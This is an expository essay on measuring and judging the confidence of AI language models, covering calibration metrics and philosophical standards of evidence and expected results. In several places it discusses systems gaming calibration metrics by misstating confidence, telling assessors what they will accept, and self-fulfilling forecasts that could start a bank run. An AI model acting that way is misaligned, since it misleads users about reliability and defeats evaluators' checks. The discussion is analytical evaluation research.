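| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.194 | 0.192 | 0.187 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.594 | 0.5 | 0.594 |

Always stating 74%, like always stating 0.7 in the earlier example, gives users no information about individual answers. It still gets a slightly better Brier score than the original system, because that system's reliability error of 0.007 is larger than its resolution of 0.0054. But the original confidences are more useful to anyone who corrects them as Foster and Hart suggest, since the corrected figures of 80% and 65% have the best Brier score of the three.

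Real models can come close to giving every answer the same confidence. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested up to 20 open-weight models on seven datasets, mostly of science and mathematics questions, and collected 685,000 responses. They warn that ECE can stay deceptively low when a model's confidences collapse into a narrow range near its average accuracy, so they publish a calibration plot alongside ECE to show how the confidences are distributed.

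### Errors from bins and small samples

An ECE computed from a test estimates the calibration error over all the questions the test represents. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes two ways this estimate can be wrong. Chance affects each bin's averages, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin.

Overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin offset each other, which lowers the estimated calibration error. If the evaluator puts all 100 answers into one bin from 50 to 100%, the average confidence is 78% and the accuracy is 74%. The ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.04 because the underconfidence at 60% offsets part of the overconfidence at 90%.

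Chance usually raises expected calibration error (ECE). A perfectly calibrated system that stated 90% sixty times and 60% forty times would rarely get exactly 54 and 24 answers right, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error. Such a system would have an average ECE of about 0.043, more than half of the 0.08 in the example. The effect is larger when bins contain fewer answers. With only ten answers, all at 90%, a perfectly calibrated system has an average ECE of 0.07.

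The example gives stronger evidence of overconfidence than of underconfidence. Assuming independent answers, a system calibrated at 90% would get 48 or fewer of 60 right only about 1.5% of the time, so the overconfidence is probably real. A system calibrated at 60% would get 26 or more of 40 right about a third of the time, so the underconfidence could easily be luck.

For squared gaps, an evaluator can estimate the contribution of chance and subtract it. In the example, chance accounts for about 0.004 of the 0.007, and subtracting it reduces the RMS error from 0.084 to 0.055. Without such a correction, binned squared error is biased. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that this bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. Müller and colleagues instead randomly resample their results 1,000 times to see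 how much the ECE varies. The resulting interval indicates the amount of noise but doesn't remove the bias.

Evaluators must also decide where to put the bin boundaries. Bins of equal width can leave some bins nearly empty. Equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers, avoid this but work badly when a model repeats a few round numbers. To divide the example into two bins of 50, the evaluator must move ten of the answers at 90% into the lower bin, and the ECE can range from 0.04 to 0.10 depending on which ten are moved. Lin and colleagues report that the number of bins and the choice between equal-width and equal-mass bins can change which confidence method ranks higher.

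Another approach avoids bins by treating ECE as a search for the most damaging way to weight the errors. Let $w$ assign each confidence level a weight between $-1$ and 1. Gopalan and Hu show that

$$\text{ECE} = \max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[w(c)\,(Y - c)\big]$$

The best choice is $-1$ wherever the system is overconfident and 1 wherever it is underconfident, which in the example gives $0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08$. Estimating ECE therefore requires only the direction of the error at each level of confidence. *V-ECE* (2026) takes these directions from a recalibration function, a rule for correcting confidences, and shows that a wrong direction affects the estimate only in proportion to how miscalibrated the system is at that point. If the function wrongly indicated overconfidence at 60%, the estimate would be $0.06 - 0.02 = 0.04$. When the evaluator fits the function on separate questions, such mistakes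 make the estimate too low on average, whereas chance makes a binned estimate too high.

Random variation in outcomes also gives a system an incentive to misstate its confidence. Suppose a system has exactly a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 60% chance on each of 40 others. If it states these figures, its expected ECE on the test is 0.043. If it states 78% for everything, its expected ECE is only about 0.031, because more of the random errors cancel in one large group. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proposes a measure that removes this incentive, because an honest forecaster's expected error is the same however the forecasts are binned. The measure relies on the variances of independent outcomes adding up. In the example, the variance in the number of right answers is 5.4 for the first group and 9.6 for the second, so the total is 15 whether or not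 the system separates them.

A system that chooses its own answers can also game a calibration metric by giving a clearly wrong answer with 0% confidence, since the stated confidence then matches the outcome. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that, when there are several possible answers, a measure that is truthful for yes-or-no forecasts is no longer truthful when applied to the confidence in the chosen answer. It also gives a corrected version.

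### Distance from calibration

ECE can also change abruptly when the confidences barely change. Suppose a system gets half its answers right and states 50% every time. Its ECE is 0. If it instead states 50.1% for the right answers and 49.9% for the wrong ones, its ECE jumps to 0.499, because accuracy is now 100% at the first confidence level and 0% at the second. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) use a two-question version of this example in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* and point out that bins of equal width don't solve the problem. An even number of bins puts a boundary at 50% and gives an error of about 0.5, while an odd number puts all the answers in the middle bin and gives an error of 0.

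Software that reads the decimals could use the second set of confidences to identify every wrong answer. A person who reads both figures as "about 50%" would notice no difference, so for them the jump in ECE is misleading.

Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring how far the confidences would have to move to become perfectly calibrated:

$$\text{dCE}(f) = \inf_{g \text{ calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,\lvert f(x) - g(x) \rvert$$

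Here $f(x)$ is the confidence the system states on question $x$, and $g$ ranges over all perfectly calibrated ways of stating confidence on the same questions. The system that states 50.1% and 49.9% has a distance of at most 0.001, because stating 50% on every question would be calibrated.

This distance depends on more than the record of confidences and outcomes. In the example with 100 answers, suppose that nothing distinguishes the questions within each group. The nearest calibrated system then states 80% and 65%, at a distance of 0.08. Now suppose instead that six of the twelve wrong answers at 90% can be identified from some feature of their questions. A system could move those six into the lower group and state 88.9% for 54 answers and 56.5% for 46, which would also be perfectly calibrated but at a distance of only 0.04. Błasiok and colleagues prove that no measure based on confidences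 and outcomes alone can determine the distance precisely. In the worst case, the largest distance that fits a given record is the square root of the smallest, up to constant factors.

They recommend measures that are close enough to this distance to be useful and that an evaluator can compute from a reasonable number of answers. One is smooth calibration error, which uses the same weights as the formula for ECE, except that they can't change faster than the confidence does. If the weight at 90% is $-1$, the weight at 60% can be at most $-0.7$, so the error in the example is $0.06 - 0.014 = 0.046$. Smooth calibration error is always within a factor of two of the smallest distance that fits the record, which is 0.04 here. Another measure, Laplace kernel calibration error, compares every pair of answers and gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. It is about 0.047 in the example.

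For evaluators who keep using bins, Błasiok and colleagues suggest shifting all the boundaries by a random amount and adding the bin width to the result. With ten bins, the example scores 0.18 instead of 0.08. Apart from sampling error, the true distance cannot exceed this cautious figure.

These refinements matter most for token probabilities, which differ for almost every answer. A model that states its confidence in round numbers produces only a few distinct values, so an evaluator can compute ECE without grouping values together if there are enough answers at each one. Small samples remain a problem in both cases. Gopalan and Hu also observe that no known measure has all the desirable properties: usefulness for decisions, ease of estimation, stability under small changes and a good extension beyond yes-or-no outcomes.

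### What the formulas take for granted

Every formula above treats the labels $y_i$ as correct, so if the answer key is wrong, the metrics measure agreement with the key. The formulas also need each answer to be either right or wrong, which suits multiple-choice questions and arithmetic better than long explanations. Suppose six of the twelve wrong answers given at 90% confidence are partly right. If the evaluator counts them as right, 54 of the 60 answers are correct and the system is perfectly calibrated at 90%. Sometimes another model makes this judgment. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to mark answers and lists the model's possible biases among the study's limitations.

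The usual margins of error also assume the questions are independent. If they are, the accuracy of 60 answers that a well-calibrated system gives at 90% confidence has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points is notable. If the 60 answers come in six sets of ten, and the answers within each set are always all right or all wrong, the standard error is about 12 points, and the same gap could easily be chance.

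A system can be well calibrated on each step of a task but not on the whole task, because the steps' outcomes may depend on each other. Lin and colleagues describe a system that must complete two steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and that states 50% confidence in each. It is perfectly calibrated on the individual steps. Multiplying the two figures gives 25% for the whole task, but the real figure is 50% if the same chance event makes both steps succeed or both fail, and 0% if one step succeeds only when the other fails.

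A further assumption is that the test questions are representative of the questions the result is supposed to describe. An ECE of 0.08 is an average over one particular mix of confidence levels. If the system stated 90% for ninety answers and 60% for ten, with the same accuracy at each level, its ECE would be 0.095. The accuracy at each level may also change with the questions, and correcting for that requires new data.

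Finally, a calibration result applies to a system only under the method the evaluator used to obtain its confidence. The evaluator has to request the confidence figure the same way throughout the test, and the result may not hold for a user who asks differently.

### One answer or repeated attempts

Because its sampling is random, a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. "I am 70% sure" could then mean that this particular answer has a 70% chance of being right, or that the model gets the question right on 70% of attempts. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call a test of the first claim response calibration and a test of the second capability calibration. The target of the second is the model's expected accuracy on a question $x$,

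$$\mu(x) = \Pr(\text{a newly sampled answer to } x \text{ is correct})$$

and they score a confidence $s$ by its squared distance from $\mu(x)$. Averaged over possible answers, the ordinary Brier score for a question is higher than this by exactly the variance of correctness:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s - Y)^2\big] = \big(s - \mu(x)\big)^2 + \mu(x)\big(1 - \mu(x)\big)$$

A model that is right on 70% of attempts and states 70% confidence has a capability score of 0, the best possible, but its expected Brier score on a single answer is 0.21.

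The record in the worked example doesn't determine the capability score. Of the 60 answers given at 90% confidence, 48 were right. The model might get each of those 60 questions right on 80% of attempts, which would make its capability score for the group $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$. Or it might always get 48 of them right and the other 12 wrong, which would make the score 0.17. An evaluator has to repeat the questions to distinguish these cases, and Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question. Their score is also stricter than ordinary calibration because the confidence has to match the model's success rate on every question, not just on average over a group.

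The distinction between whether one answer is right and how often the model is right matters when predicting the benefit of more attempts. A model that is right on 20% of attempts has a 97% chance of producing at least one right answer in 16 attempts. But if its first answer was wrong, a perfect judge of that answer would give it 0%, and a forecast based on this figure would stay at 0% however many attempts followed. Yang and colleagues tested this on 500 mathematics problems. For the model Qwen3-8B and 64 attempts, forecasts based on perfect knowledge of one answer had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.013 for forecasts from a probe trained to predict expected accuracy from the model's activations.

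They also asked three models to estimate, before answering a question, how likely they were to get it right. They used the capability score to compare these estimates with confidences drawn at random between 0 and 1. gpt-oss-20b's estimates scored better than the random ones on all seven datasets, but Qwen3-8B's scored worse on three. Both are fairly small open models, so the comparison mainly shows how much results can vary between models.

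Response calibration is the relevant test for a user deciding whether to rely on a particular answer. Capability calibration is more useful to someone deciding beforehand which model to use or how many attempts to pay for. Asking a model for "your confidence" doesn't specify which is meant, and an evaluator who scores the reply against the wrong event may blame the model for the question's ambiguity.

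### Rankings that change with the metric or the wording

A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows that the choice of event can reverse a ranking of confidence methods. They gave each of 100,000 questions a random difficulty and generated ten answers to each, which were less likely to be right on harder questions. One method was told whether each answer was right and stated 100% or 0%. Another was told only the difficulty and stated the chance of success on that question, whatever the answer. Scoring the methods on single answers gave the first a perfect Brier score of 0 and the second 0.17. Scoring them on expected accuracy, as Yang and colleagues would, makes the second perfect and gives the first about 0.17.

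The second method also had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it would give right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. A method can therefore get a good AUROC by recognising hard questions, even if it cannot recognise wrong answers. Xia and colleagues propose checking separately whether confidence changes when an answer's meaning changes, and whether it stays the same when only the phrasing changes.

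The researchers then tested five confidence methods on nine language models, using questions from four datasets. The top-ranked method depended on the metric. Averaged over the models, P(True) had the best AUROC, while a separate classifier trained to predict whether answers were correct had the best Brier score. The classifier was also steadier than P(True) when they reworded their instructions, but less responsive when the meaning of the answer changed.

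Stated confidence was the most sensitive to rewording. The researchers kept each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence in seven ways, varying the scale, the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") and whether the reply was a number or a phrase. In one case, GPT-4o's confidence in the same answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and the average variation was much smaller. Larger models were generally steadier than small ones. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer systems may well differ.

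The choice of confidence signal can matter as much as the wording. Müller and colleagues applied four methods to the same stored responses, so differences in the answers could not explain differences in the results. In models trained to follow instructions, they found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy, but sampling agreement was well calibrated. A reader's conclusion about whether these models gave any usable sign of their own reliability would therefore depend on which result they saw.

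Their summary measure can miss overconfidence. For each model and dataset, they calculated the correlation between the confidence and accuracy of the bins, counting every non-empty bin equally. The system in the worked example would get a perfect correlation of 1 despite its overconfidence at 90%, because it has only two bins and the one with higher confidence has higher accuracy.

If an evaluator tries several wordings and publishes the best score, some of the apparent improvement will be due to luck. She can avoid this by choosing the wording using one set of questions and calculating the published score using another.

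## The evidence-relative standard: judging confidence by what the evidence supported

None of the calibration metrics uses the reasons a system had for stating its confidence. By the evidence-relative standard, those reasons are what matters.

### Lucky guesses and well-supported mistakes

The classic case for judging this way comes from the mathematician W. K. Clifford. In *The Ethics of Belief*, Clifford (1877) imagined a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe, talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks. Clifford holds the owner guilty of their deaths, however sincere he was, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". In a second version, the ship completes this voyage and many more. Clifford considers the owner exactly as guilty, because the fault lies in how he came by his belief.

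Clifford was writing about moral guilt and outright belief, but his point also applies to probabilities. Suppose a second system answers the question about the bridge without looking anything up, and states 90% confidence in 1931. It happens to be right, so its squared error is 0.01, against 0.81 for the system that read three sources and answered 1932. Someone with a question about another bridge should still prefer the system that reads sources. That system would probably have the better average Brier score over enough bridges, even though the guess scored better on this one.

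A speaker can also follow the evidence-relative standard without knowing the truth. An evaluator can, at least in principle, apply it to a single statement by asking how strongly the three sources support 1932.

### Evidential probability

Evidential probability is the degree to which evidence supports a claim. It can't be anyone's actual confidence, since people misjudge evidence. The philosopher Timothy Williamson also rejects equating it with the confidence a perfectly rational agent would have with the same evidence. Eder reconstructs his argument in *Evidential Probabilities and Credences*.

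Let $a$ be a logical truth so complicated that, on our evidence, probably nobody is confident of it, and let $b$ be the claim that nobody is confident of $a$. An ideal agent with our evidence would be confident of $b$. Since $a$ cannot be false, $b$ is equivalent to "$a$ and $b$", and an ideal agent gives equivalent claims the same credence. The agent would then be confident both that $a$ is true and that nobody is confident of $a$, which is self-defeating. Williamson concludes that no ideal agent could have our evidence, because such an agent would be confident of $a$ and know that it was, which would give it evidence we lack.

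Williamson instead treats evidential probability as an objective quantity that doesn't depend on anybody's credences. He starts from a distribution $P$ that measures "something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses prior to investigation". The probability of a hypothesis $h$ on evidence $e$ is then

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(h \wedge e)}{P(e)}$$

He does not define intrinsic plausibility precisely, and argues that it is sometimes best to theorise with a vague but powerful notion.

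Eder thinks two of the argument's premises are less secure than they look. She also points out that, even if the argument works, evidential probability could still be defined as the credence one ought to have given the evidence. This definition doesn't mention an ideal agent, so it doesn't matter whether such an agent could have our evidence. She allows that the definition has drawbacks some philosophers may not accept.

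On either view, an evaluator can't define the right confidence as whatever a better model would give. She could ask a stronger model how well the three sources support 1932, but its figure would be only an estimate. The stronger model might misread the sources, or might draw on information about the town that was unavailable to the first system.

### Negligent falsehoods

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) used a similar idea in *Truthful AI*, which proposes a standard for what AI systems say. They want AI systems to make fewer false statements, but they consider it unfair to penalise a system when all the information pointed the wrong way. They would therefore penalise only negligent falsehoods, statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. An assessor would consider what information the system had access to, how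 well contemporary AI could understand the topic, and what standards of evidence suit the field, but not why the system made the statement.

The assessors use everything now known, including discoveries made after the system made a statement, to decide whether the statement is likely to be false. They judge whether it was negligent by what an AI system could have recognised at the time. In the bridge case, the claim is certainly false because someone has found the misprint, but it was not negligent if no source the system could easily have consulted gave the right year.

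The assessors would compare a system with other AI systems, without making allowances for its weaknesses. Otherwise a company could escape blame by deploying a weak system, or one that seemed weak. Evans and colleagues describe a hat-selling system that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all other systems in the trade would say something more truthful, or say that they didn't know.

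This comparison fails if every system in the trade has the same incentive to exaggerate. The assessors could instead train benchmark systems to score statements for accuracy from 0 to 1. A statement would then be negligent if both the assessors and the benchmark scored it below some threshold. A stated probability would be an exception if it fell between the assessors' figure and the benchmark's. Suppose the assessors, who know about the misprint, give 1932 a probability of 2%, and the benchmark gives it 90%. A system that stated 60% would not be negligent, because it did better than the benchmark.

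Avoiding negligence is a minimum requirement, and a system could meet it and still be miscalibrated. Evans and colleagues list calibration as a separate property to test, since only clearly wrong probabilities count as negligent. A system that stated 85% whenever its evidence supported 75% might never be negligent but would be overconfident every time.

They also distinguish truthful systems from honest ones. An honest system asserts only what it believes, so honesty is closely related to faithfulness. A truthful system mostly avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it believes. They make truthfulness the main target partly because there is no settled way to identify an AI system's beliefs. They also worry that rewarding honesty could backfire. If developers reward the hat seller both for sales and for saying only what it believes, it may come to believe that the hats block all ultraviolet light.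 It would then pass a test of honesty, but its claim would still be negligent if other systems could see that it was false.

### Truth and credibility

In practice, assessors can only test whether a statement is credible, because they must rely on their own view of what is true. The easiest way for a developer to pass is to train a system to say what assessors will accept. This does little harm where the assessors are right. But if they share a popular misconception, a system that corrects it will fail, and benchmark systems trained to predict their judgments will repeat the mistake. Users who hear that a system is certified as truthful may then trust it too much.

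Evans and colleagues foresee some of this danger. They would mark many judgments as provisional and, where possible, reverse penalties for claims that later prove true. They would also permit any statement that expresses enough doubt. A system could even say that the earth seems flat to it if it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

That rule protects dissent but can conflict with the evidence-relative standard. A system with excellent evidence against a popular belief would have to understate its confidence to be safe. The understatement might also mislead readers, who could reasonably take a hedge from a knowledgeable system as a sign that the question is open.

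Outcome-based tests are open to much the same criticism, because the people who write an answer key can also share a misconception. But a test for negligence gives assessors more chances to make mistakes, because they must judge both what is true and what a system could have recognised.

### Different conclusions from the same evidence

The evidence-relative standard may allow more than one level of confidence for the same evidence. In *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, Horowitz defines permissivism as the view that, for at least some bodies of evidence, different rational agents can respond with different credences.

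The sources on the bridge show how this could happen. Suppose the bridge could have opened in any of eleven years, all equally likely beforehand. A source that does its own research gives the right year 90% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the other ten. If all three sources did their own research, their agreement makes 1932 more than 99.99% likely. If two of them copied the third, 1932 is only 90% likely. A reader who initially thought there was a 5% chance of copying should end up 99.3% confident in 1932, and one who thought there was a 90% chance should end up 91% confident. Both have read the same documents and followed the laws of probability. The difference matters to the owner of the plaque, who should telephone the archive unless he is more than 99% confident.

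Some philosophers have suggested that people's values could also justify different credences. Horowitz discusses a case from Thomas Kelly in which two people have the same evidence about an election. One cares more about believing truths and is 70% confident that the Democrat will win, while the other cares more about avoiding errors and is 60% confident. Horowitz replies that their values don't justify this difference if both measure accuracy with strictly proper scores. The two people may prefer different scores, but if the evidence supports 70%, stating 70% gives the best expected result under every such score.

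Her argument doesn't rule out other grounds for permissivism, and the disagreement about copying doesn't depend on anyone's values. A defender of the evidence-relative standard can respond by accepting a range of confidence levels. On the three sources, 91% and 99% might both be reasonable, while 30% and 100% would not be. The standard then no longer detects moderate overconfidence. Many permissivists also agree that some evidence supports only one level of confidence. Someone who knows only that a fair coin is about to be tossed should give heads 50%, and experiments with known probabilities use cases like this.

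### What counts as a model's evidence

Some language models may not need to match their confidence to the evidence. A model trained only to predict text should give a high probability to "seven years of bad luck" after "breaking a mirror brings", because that is what people write. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that the credences of such models need not always follow the laws of probability, but that those of models fine-tuned for truthfulness should. The same distinction seems reasonable for matching confidence to evidence.

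Even for a model trained to be truthful, "its evidence" could mean several things. The broadest reading includes everything in its training text. The model's confidence would then be judged against even a sentence that appeared once in training and that the model cannot look up again, much like holding a person responsible for every page she has ever read.

A narrower reading includes only what the model retained, but retention comes in degrees. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly. Two of those questions reversed the direction of the fact. For instance, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first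 gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without first working through intermediate steps. Letting models work through those steps recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not directly know. The researchers compare this to having a word on the tip of the tongue.

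Some retained information may be even harder to reach. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the internal activations of three small open models. It ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score based on the models' output probabilities, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. The researchers also manually added the correct answer wherever a model had failed to produce it. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model had not generated it in 1,000 attempts. The classifier had learned from about 2,000 other questions, so its success shows that the activations contained the information, but not that the model could have used it.

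Suppose a model states 30% confidence that Oasis was the band at the Boardwalk club. That figure may be far too low if the model's evidence includes every fact it has encoded, but it may be right if the evidence includes only what the model can recall at that moment. In the second case, a few more seconds of reasoning might change both the evidence and the confidence it supports.

Evidence in the prompt is easier to assess because an evaluator can read it. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats text in the prompt as the evidence and compares how models respond to true, conflicting and irrelevant passages. But a model should also draw on what else it knows. If a document dates a steel suspension bridge to 1392, a model that knows some of the history of steel should suspect a misprint.

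Finally, the evidence can include information the system could have looked up. Clifford describes islanders who publicly accuse a religious group of stealing children. A commission finds that the group is innocent and that the accusers could easily have learned this from a fair inquiry. Evans and colleagues similarly count all the information that a system could easily access. If a developer or owner should have given the system some information and didn't, Evans and colleagues would plausibly hold the developer or owner responsible.

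Evaluations are clearer when they treat a poor search and a poor reading of the results as separate faults. If the county archive had put its records online, the system that answered 1932 should perhaps have checked them, even though 90% was the right confidence given the three sources it had read. Evaluators also need different definitions of a model's evidence for different purposes. A user deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know whether the confidence fits what the model can draw on in ordinary use. A developer may be more interested in what the model encoded but failed to recall.

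### Mathematics and limited reasoners

Mathematical questions cause a different problem. If the evidence $E$ entails an answer $A$, then "$A$ and $E$" is true exactly when $E$ is true, so

$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(A \wedge E)}{P(E)} = 1$$

Suppose a system without a calculator has to estimate the probability that 1,022,117 is prime. It tries every prime below 100 and finds that none divides the number. About 60% of numbers of this size that pass the same check are prime, so 60% seems a sensible answer. In fact, 1,022,117 is 1,009 times 1,013. This follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the evidential probability that the number is prime was already 0 when the system answered.

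A system that guessed 0% without doing any arithmetic would have matched the evidence perfectly. The standard was supposed to distinguish good judgment from lucky guesses, but here it rewards a lucky guess. The same problem arises outside pure mathematics, such as when a system predicts what a program will print, because the code and the input usually determine the answer.

Williamson's account doesn't help, because the logical truth in his argument has a probability of 1 even though nobody is confident of it. Eder mentions one dissenter, David Christensen, who argues that even an ideal agent may rationally doubt its own logical abilities and so be less than certain of a logical truth. She calls the assumption behind his argument controversial. Even if it is true, his argument would not explain why the right figure here is 60% rather than 95%.

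A limited reasoner therefore needs a measure that depends on the work it has done. One candidate is the share of claims passing the same checks that are true, which is 60% here. Another comes from the negligence standard, which takes account of what contemporary AI could work out. By that measure, 60% is acceptable from a system with no tools and little time, but poor from one that can run code, because a computer can factorise the number almost instantly.

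### Justified credence and reliable grounds

Some philosophers have tried to connect evidence and outcomes by defining justified credence in terms of how reliable its grounds are. *What is justified credence?* (Richard Pettigrew, 2018) begins with two people who are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira has noticed that about nine in ten days like today were followed by a sunny day. Halim is confident only because he likes the sun. Their forecasts and the outcome are the same, so they would get the same score on this occasion, but only Aafira's credence seems justified.

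Weng Hong Tang explains the difference through the ground of a credence, meaning the information a person actually took into account in forming it. In the version that Pettigrew considers, a credence of $x$ in a claim $X$, based on ground $g$, is justified if

$$P(X \mid \text{the person has } g) \approx x$$

where $P$ is an objective probability. Tang understands this roughly as how often claims like $X$ would be true when someone had a ground like $g$. Aafira's ground goes with sunshine about 90% of the time. Halim's wishes have no connection with the weather.

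A credence can fit the evidence it is based on and still ignore other evidence. Suppose someone draws ball 73 from an urn in which half of the 100 balls are white. He sees that the ball is white, but considers only its number and so gives a 50% probability that it is white. His credence fits the evidence he used, but everything he saw supports a figure near 100%. Pettigrew treats fitting the evidence used and fitting all the evidence as two kinds of justification. If an AI system read three sources but took account of only one, its confidence could be justified by that source but not by all three together.

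Jeff Dunn calls a process for producing credences reliable if the credences it produces, and those it would produce in similar situations, are well calibrated. Pettigrew examines a theory that adds a claim Dunn does not make, that a credence is justified if a reliable process produced it. The problem for this theory is that every credence belongs to many processes. The system's 90% might come from "trusting three sources that agree" or from "trusting three local sources that agree and share a phrase", and these may differ in reliability. Pettigrew adapts Juan Comesaña's solution, which identifies the process by the ground the person actually used. With that change, Dunn's approach and Tang's count the same credences as justified.

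Neither approach explains why anyone should want a credence to match this frequency rather than, say, the share of people with the same ground who believe the claim. Pettigrew doesn't think calibration is valuable enough in itself to be the reason, because it is too easy to achieve. In his account, credences matter because of their relation to the truth, and a justified credence is the one with the best expected accuracy given its ground. If accuracy is measured by a continuous and strictly proper score, that credence is the objective probability, so his account picks out the same credences as the other two.

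The theory works well for the bridge example. The 90% was justified if dates are right nine times out of ten when three sources of that kind agree, even though this date was wrong. The theory could also justify 60% in the arithmetic example, but only if "claims like this" means claims about other numbers that pass the same check. If the phrase means the same claim in other possible situations, the frequency is 0, because 1,022,117 is not prime in any of them. Pettigrew notes that saying what the objective probability is poses a substantial problem, and sets it aside.

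These theories can also disagree with the evidence-relative standard when a system's surroundings are worse than they appear. Suppose every guidebook and website in the county got its dates from one careless historian, so that only 40% of the dates on which three sources agree are right. If nothing available to the system reveals this, its sources look as good as they would anywhere else, so its 90% confidence fits the evidence it had. A reliability theorist would still call that confidence unjustified.

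## The prospective standard: judging confidence by its expected results

A system that has read its sources correctly can still state the confidence level they support, adjust it slightly for a careless reader, look for another source, or decline to answer. The prospective standard compares these options by the results expected from each beforehand. It comes from moral philosophy, where the problem was how people should act when they don't know which act is best.

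### Jill's three drugs

Michael Zimmerman defends the prospective view of moral obligation in his book *Living with Uncertainty* (2008). Smith (2011) sets out and criticises his argument in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*. Zimmerman compares three accounts of what a person ought to do. On the objective view, she ought to do what is in fact best. On the subjective view, she ought to do what she believes is best. On the prospective view, she ought to choose the act with the greatest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable her evidence makes them.

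His main example is a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B would certainly cure him partially. On her evidence, drugs A and C each have a 50% chance of curing him completely and a 50% chance of killing him. In fact, A would cure him and C would kill him.

| Option | Possible outcomes and their values | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure (50) or death (−100) | −25 | 50 |
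| Drug B | Partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Complete cure (50) or death (−100) | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

Under the objective view, Jill should give drug A. Zimmerman replies that a conscientious doctor would give drug B, although she can be sure that some other drug would work better. He also holds that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes is wrong. He concludes that giving drug B cannot be wrong, so the objective view must be false.

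Zimmerman was writing about moral obligation. Extending his view to stated probabilities means treating the statement of a figure as an act with possible outcomes. It also requires specifying which outcomes count, such as accuracy, money or safety, and for whom. The prospective standard still depends partly on the evidence-relative one, because Zimmerman's probabilities are the degrees of belief that the agent's evidence warrants. A system that misreads its sources can therefore also misjudge the expected results of stating a figure.

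### Smith's objections

Smith first attacks the premise about conscientious people. If Jill had philosophical evidence that made the objective view 99.998% likely to be correct, she should still give drug B because the alternatives are far too dangerous, even though she would then be 99.998% likely to be acting wrongly. Zimmerman accepts that a conscientious person may risk doing wrong, but Smith finds no good reason why a 99.998% chance of wrongdoing should be acceptable when certainty is not.

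Smith's second objection is that Zimmerman's argument would also refute his own view. Harry, another doctor, is treating a patient with a tremor. He knows the possible outcomes of two treatments and of doing nothing, but cannot estimate their probabilities. The worst outcome has a value of −30 if he does nothing, −110 with one treatment and −160 with the other. A reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the greatest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor might still do nothing, to avoid the risk that his patient loses the use of a hand. By Zimmerman's reasoning, the prospective view would then be false, and Harry would really be obliged to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Smith considers this a wild conclusion and infers that the argument cannot establish any account of obligation.

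Zimmerman answers that people in Harry's position ought to do what is prospectively best whether or not they know what that is, though he admits that this is unhelpful. Someone could also reply that Harry's evidence does determine the expected values, because with nothing to distinguish the two treatments, their expected values are equal and higher than that of doing nothing. That reply preserves the definition, but it implies that Harry ought to risk his patient's hand.

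The extension to stated confidence can be defended against both objections because it relies on a weaker claim than Zimmerman's. He wants the single correct sense of "ought", and rejects the suggestion that Jill objectively ought to give drug A and subjectively ought to give drug B. An evaluator of AI systems can accept separate verdicts like these. She can record that a statement was inaccurate, that the evidence supported it and that it had good prospects, without deciding which verdict is the real one.

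Harry's lack of information is harder to deal with, since a system often knows little about who will read its answer or how much a mistake would harm them. Minimizing the worst-case result doesn't solve this problem in general. For a yes-or-no claim, a stated confidence of 50% gives the best worst-case Brier score whatever the evidence, so a system that followed this rule would give readers no information about whether such claims are true.

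### When the two standards agree

The algebra that shows why the Brier score rewards candour also applies when the probability comes from the evidence. The expected score for a single statement is then best if the system states the probability that the evidence gives the claim. In the bridge example, where that probability is 90%, the expected score is 0.09 for stating 90%, 0.10 for stating 80% or 100%, and 0.73 for stating 10% (lower is better). Under any other strictly proper score, the expected score is also best at 90%.

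The result assumes that the system has settled on its answer, that it must give a figure for it, that only the score counts, and that stating the figure does not affect whether the claim is true. The last condition fails if, for example, a bank has a 10% chance of failing when a widely read system states a low probability of failure, but a 95% chance when it states a high one, because depositors then rush to withdraw their money. Either 10% or 95% would be correct once stated. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for the first and 0.0475 for the second, so a system that chose its figure only to minimize that score would state 95% and start a bank run.

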